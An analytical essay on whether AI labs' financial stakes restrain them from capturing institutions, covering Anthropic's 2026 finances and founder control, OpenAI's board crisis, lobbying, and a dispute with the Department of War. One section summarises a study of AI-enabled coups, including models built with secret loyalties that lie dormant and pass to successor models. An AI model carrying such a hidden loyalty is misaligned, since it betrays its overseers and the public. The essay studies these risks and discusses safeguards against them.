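Claude owned nothing in that experiment, but Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion after its shares began trading in November 2026. The argument about stakes therefore applies more directly to the company than to its models. An AI lab, meaning a company that develops the most capable AI models, needs customers, investors, staff, chips, and courts that enforce its contracts. It would lose a fortune if it broke with the institutions that make these available.

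People seem to assume that a dominant AI lab would keep to institutions it profits from more often than they argue for it. Hanson and Barnett wrote out versions of the argument for robots and AI systems, but no one has set out the version for labs in equal detail. How much a lab would lose also depends on what it captures. It could take over its own governing body and keep every customer, bend the rules that apply to it, or help to seize a state.

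### What the company could lose

Anthropic's finances are unusually visible because it had to publish them before selling shares. In the third quarter of 2026, it took in $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and made an operating loss of $567 million (Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, and had committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing. That commitment is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate.

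These commitments show how much Anthropic depends on its suppliers, but they are not part of its stake. If the company collapsed, it would leave most of these commitments unpaid, so the suppliers would bear some of the loss.

The owners' stake is the $1.1 trillion. Since the company was making no operating profit, nearly all of that is money investors expect it to earn later. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and that Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. If the plan works, Anthropic's stake will grow, but the company may also need other people less.

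For now, Anthropic depends heavily on cloud companies, which rent out computing power. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* that Anthropic must pay at least $121.3 billion to Google by 2033 and $110 billion to Amazon by 2036, whether or not it uses their computers. About 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through cloud companies' marketplaces. Anthropic warns investors that these companies may put their own computing needs first.

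Amazon or Google could therefore do Anthropic serious harm by cutting it off. However, together they own 28% of the company, a stake worth over $300 billion, and several chip companies also bought shares. Cutting Anthropic off would cost its suppliers a lot of money, which makes the threat less believable. But Amazon and Google also sell competing models, so they would recover some of their losses as Anthropic's customers switched to them.

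### What the founders could lose

A company's stake deters capture only if it influences the people who make the decisions. Anthropic's seven founders each held about $20 billion in shares the day after trading began, according to *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Together they owned about 13% of the company and controlled 50.1% of the shareholders' votes.

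The votes come from a single special share, not from the founders' ordinary shares. The special share pays nothing, and issuing new stock cannot dilute it. A founder keeps a say in how it votes even after giving away 98% of their other shares (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). All seven founders have pledged to give away 80%, though the pledge is not legally binding.

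| Part of their shares the founders keep | Founders' combined share of the company | Fall in the company's value that costs them $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| All | 13% | $8 billion |
| 20% | 2.5% | $40 billion |
| 2% | 0.25% | $400 billion |

If the founders could gain $1 billion privately from some decision, their present shares would deter them if it cost the company more than $8 billion. After they have kept their pledge, the decision would have to cost the company more than $40 billion to deter them. The same gap between votes and ownership lets a family at the top of a pyramid of companies collect private benefits of control.

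The calculation probably understates the founders' interest in the share price. They chose the causes that will get the money, so a fall in the price would still matter to them. Giving shares away also weakens the temptation to put profit ahead of safety, though it weakens the deterrent to other kinds of harm too.

Even the full $20 billion may deter a founder less than one would expect, because a founder who loses half of it still has $10 billion and can live as before. Premise 5, that the holder decides by the value of the stake, is weak if the temptation is power or a conviction about how AI should develop.

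The founders also face checks unrelated to their stake. If most of them cannot agree, their special share votes the way the public does. A separate trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees' share pays nothing either. But Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The largest outside owners, Amazon and Google, have no vote on most matters. Anthropic has therefore given most of the formal power to people whose votes carry no financial risk, and the investors with the most to lose cannot stop them.

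### OpenAI's board and its employees

OpenAI has already had a fight over its governing body. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and from 2019 it raised money through a subsidiary that capped investors' profits. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary and owed its duty to OpenAI's mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits all of humanity. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had told the US Senate that he owned no equity in the company.

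On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered to hire him and anyone who wanted to follow. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many had expected to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Within five days the company agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had voted him out left the board.

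The employees had a large stake and acted to protect it, which fits the deterrence argument. But they were protecting the company's value from the body that was supposed to be able to put the public first. Their threat worked because they could leave and take most of what was valuable with them, much as participants can when they fork a blockchain.

Capture is too strong a word for this. The board explained Altman's dismissal badly, and many employees may honestly have thought it was a mistake. They only threatened to resign, which was their right. An outside law firm later concluded that the dismissal followed a breakdown in trust and that Altman's conduct had not required it.

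The episode still bears on premise 4, that capture destroys the stake's value. OpenAI's customers stayed, and two years later the company was worth about $500 billion. If a lab's staff and executives override its governing body, its customers may hardly notice.

On 28 October 2025 OpenAI completed a restructuring that removed the caps on profits. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the new company, Microsoft had about 27%, and employees and other investors had the remaining 47%. The Foundation kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. OpenAI had planned to end the nonprofit's control but dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, after public objections and talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

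OpenAI said it made the change because it needed far more capital than investors would provide on the old terms. Whether the change took anything from the public depends on how much the company eventually earns. Under the old terms, profits above the caps would have gone to the nonprofit. If OpenAI's profits are modest, the Foundation's 26% stake could easily be worth more than the right to those excess profits. If they are enormous, the Foundation has given up a great deal, though it received a warrant for more shares if the price rises more than tenfold after 15 years.

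Investors stood to gain from removing the caps, so the nonprofit's supporters could not rely on investors' stakes to protect the nonprofit's claim. Public officials with legal power over charities did influence the result.

### Money and the making of rules

Economists use the term *regulatory capture* for rules that come to serve the industry they are supposed to restrain. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often want regulation because it can keep competitors out. Suppose a safety rule costs every AI lab $100 million a year. That is about 0.15% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate, but it would put a start-up that takes in $50 million out of business. A large lab might therefore gain more from reduced competition than it spends on complying with the rule.

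Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts about how AI companies might influence policy. Fifteen mentioned companies setting the agenda, 13 mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, and ten mentioned influence over academic research. These are expert opinions about the channels of influence and do not measure how much any policy changed.

OpenAI spent $2.22 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, almost double the previous year's figure, and Anthropic spent $3.53 million, almost triple, according to *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, digi.no's Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report. Older companies still spent more. Google spent about $6.5 million in the same six months, and *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) put Meta's spending at $5.9 million in the third quarter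 alone.

Campaign donations were much larger. *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), a study by Campaign Legal Center, which wants tighter limits on such spending, counts over $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors before the midterm elections. A 0.02% rise in Anthropic's market value alone would have been worth more than the whole industry's donations.

Most of the campaign money went through two opposing networks. Leading the Future favors light regulation and one set of national rules in place of state laws. Its large donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, favors stronger safeguards. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred a nonprofit linked to Public First from spending its millions on elections, but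 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave the network's political arm $1 million.

The AI super PAC networks' biggest fight was a Democratic primary in New York, where they spent more than $21 million for and against Alex Bores, who co-wrote a state AI safety law. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the networks spent a total of $79 million across 68 congressional races. Most of the Republicans they backed in the closest races lost, and Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

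Company funding alone does not make any of this capture. A lab may sincerely believe that 50 different state laws would be unworkable, or that a safety measure is pointless unless its rivals have to adopt it too. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as taking the second position on slowing AI development, which the company will not do alone. Either belief also suits the company that holds it, so sincerity does not settle whether the resulting law would take something from other people.

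A lab's stake in the economy does little by itself to restrain the lab. Anthropic's revenue is roughly 0.2% of US economic output. By Olson's reasoning about lobbies, a company of that size would bear only about 0.2% of a law's cost to the country, so it could profit from a law that cost the country more than $400 for every dollar the company gained. The legislature and the courts that enforce the company's contracts would keep working after such a law passed.

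Voters seem to have limited the networks more than any concern for share value did. Only 5% of the networks' direct spending went to contested races in the general election. Observers told Sledge this was because the companies had realised how unpopular AI had become. A lab can reasonably fear losing customers or provoking harsher laws, so its stake may have helped restrain it, but only because other people were able and willing to react.

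### A government that can hurt a lab

The best evidence that a lab cannot do as it likes comes from Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War. Anthropic refused to relax contract terms that prohibited certain uses of Claude, and the department then excluded Claude from its supply chain. Two of three D.C. Circuit judges upheld the exclusion on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

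Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes US companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, Law360 reported in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) notes in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* that a federal court in California had found a parallel designation, made under another law, to be unconstitutional retaliation.

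The government could hurt Anthropic, and the company went to court instead of defying it, as a participant with a lot to lose should. But the punishment was bearable, since investors paid $81.3 billion for Anthropic's shares less than two months after the ruling. A government could do far more damage by cutting off a lab's supply of chips.

Anthropic also risked losing government business to keep limits on how people use its model. It may have acted on principle, or judged that its staff and customers would punish it for giving in. If it acted on principle, that is reassuring about this decision, but the size of its stake would then be a poor guide to what it will do next.

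A lab's dependence on a government can also make capture easier when the government's own leaders attempt it, because a lab that fears losing its contracts and chips has a reason to obey those leaders. The more the lab's owners have at stake, the stronger that reason is.

### Using AI to seize a state

Nobody has used advanced AI to carry out a coup, so any account of one is a forecast. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) starts from the fact that anyone seizing a state has always needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep working. If enough of them refuse, the coup fails. AI systems that could do their jobs would remove the need for their cooperation.

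They describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to one leader instead of to the law. Someone inside a lab could build a secret loyalty into its models. That loyalty might lie dormant in systems an army had bought for ordinary purposes, and models that help design their successors could pass it on. A few people could also keep exclusive access to models much better than any others at hacking, planning or designing weapons.

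According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a majority of the judges in the Pentagon case accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic does have that ability, but this is not evidence that it has ever built a secret loyalty into them.

Premise 2, that the stake is worth more than what could be taken, would be false for a lab's leaders if one could put a price on a state. The US government alone spends about $7 trillion a year, more than six times the value of all of Anthropic's shares. Premise 4 is also doubtful, because rulers who wanted the lab's products would keep it supplied with chips and electricity, and they could leave commercial courts alone while abolishing elections. Foreign customers and many employees might leave, but the lab's value could rise if the new rulers banned its competitors.

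The expected penalty works differently too. A thief who succeeds may still go to prison, but someone who takes over a state also controls the courts. If q is the probability that a coup succeeds, the expected penalty is roughly

F = (1 − q) × punishment for failure

If coup plotters are punished only when they fail, an even chance of success leaves them with a 50% chance of punishment. If better AI raises their chance of success to 90%, their chance of punishment falls to 10%. A life sentence that deters coup attempts today could therefore become a much weaker deterrent without any change in the law.

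Davidson and his co-authors propose safeguards to prevent this rather than relying on anyone's stake. They want developers to train models to refuse to help with a coup, let outsiders check models for secret loyalties, and share powerful capabilities among several independent groups so that no small group has sole access. These measures would lower q and restore something like the old need for cooperation, because a plotter would again face people, or AI systems, that could refuse to help.

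At present, a lab's own employees are part of that protection. When OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, employees threatened to resign, and the board's decision was reversed in five days because the company could not operate without them. If AI takes over most of a lab's research, such a threat will carry much less weight, whether employees are supporting a chief executive or trying to stop one.

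### A lab that needs other people less

A lab with a large enough lead might not have to seize anything. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers whether the country that leads in AI could become dominant through economic growth alone, without aggression towards anyone. The essay describes its conclusions as tentative.

A gap in growth rates compounds quickly. Suppose a country produces 10% of the world's output and grows by 30% a year, while everyone else grows by 3%. After about nine and a half years, it produces half of the total. It has broken no rule, so other countries have had no violation to punish, and by then they may be unable to punish one.

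A growing lead would also weaken the deterrent that comes from repeated dealings. Suppose a lab earns $10 billion a year by keeping to the rules and would earn $2 billion a year if it broke them, because suppliers and customers would abandon it. If a dollar due next year is worth 90 cents today, the income it would lose in later years is worth $72 billion today. Now suppose the lab develops its own robots and chip factories and could earn $9 billion a year without anyone's cooperation. The future income it would lose by breaking the rules is then worth $9 billion, an eighth as much, even though it still earns $10 billion a year by keeping to them and its stake looks as large as ever to an outsider.

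A company would find it much harder than a country would to capture the system, because its factories and power stations would be in some government's territory. That government could tax, regulate or seize them while the company was still fairly weak.

Anthropic's record so far also suggests growing dependence on other companies. The share of its revenue that comes through cloud marketplaces rose from 11% in 2023 to 44% in 2026, and its growth has led it to promise suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars. It is building dedicated infrastructure, which Nolan says will let it replace expensive short-term computing, but it still has to buy the chips. A lab would become independent only if AI could do what those suppliers do, and there are forecasts about that but no financial accounts to check.
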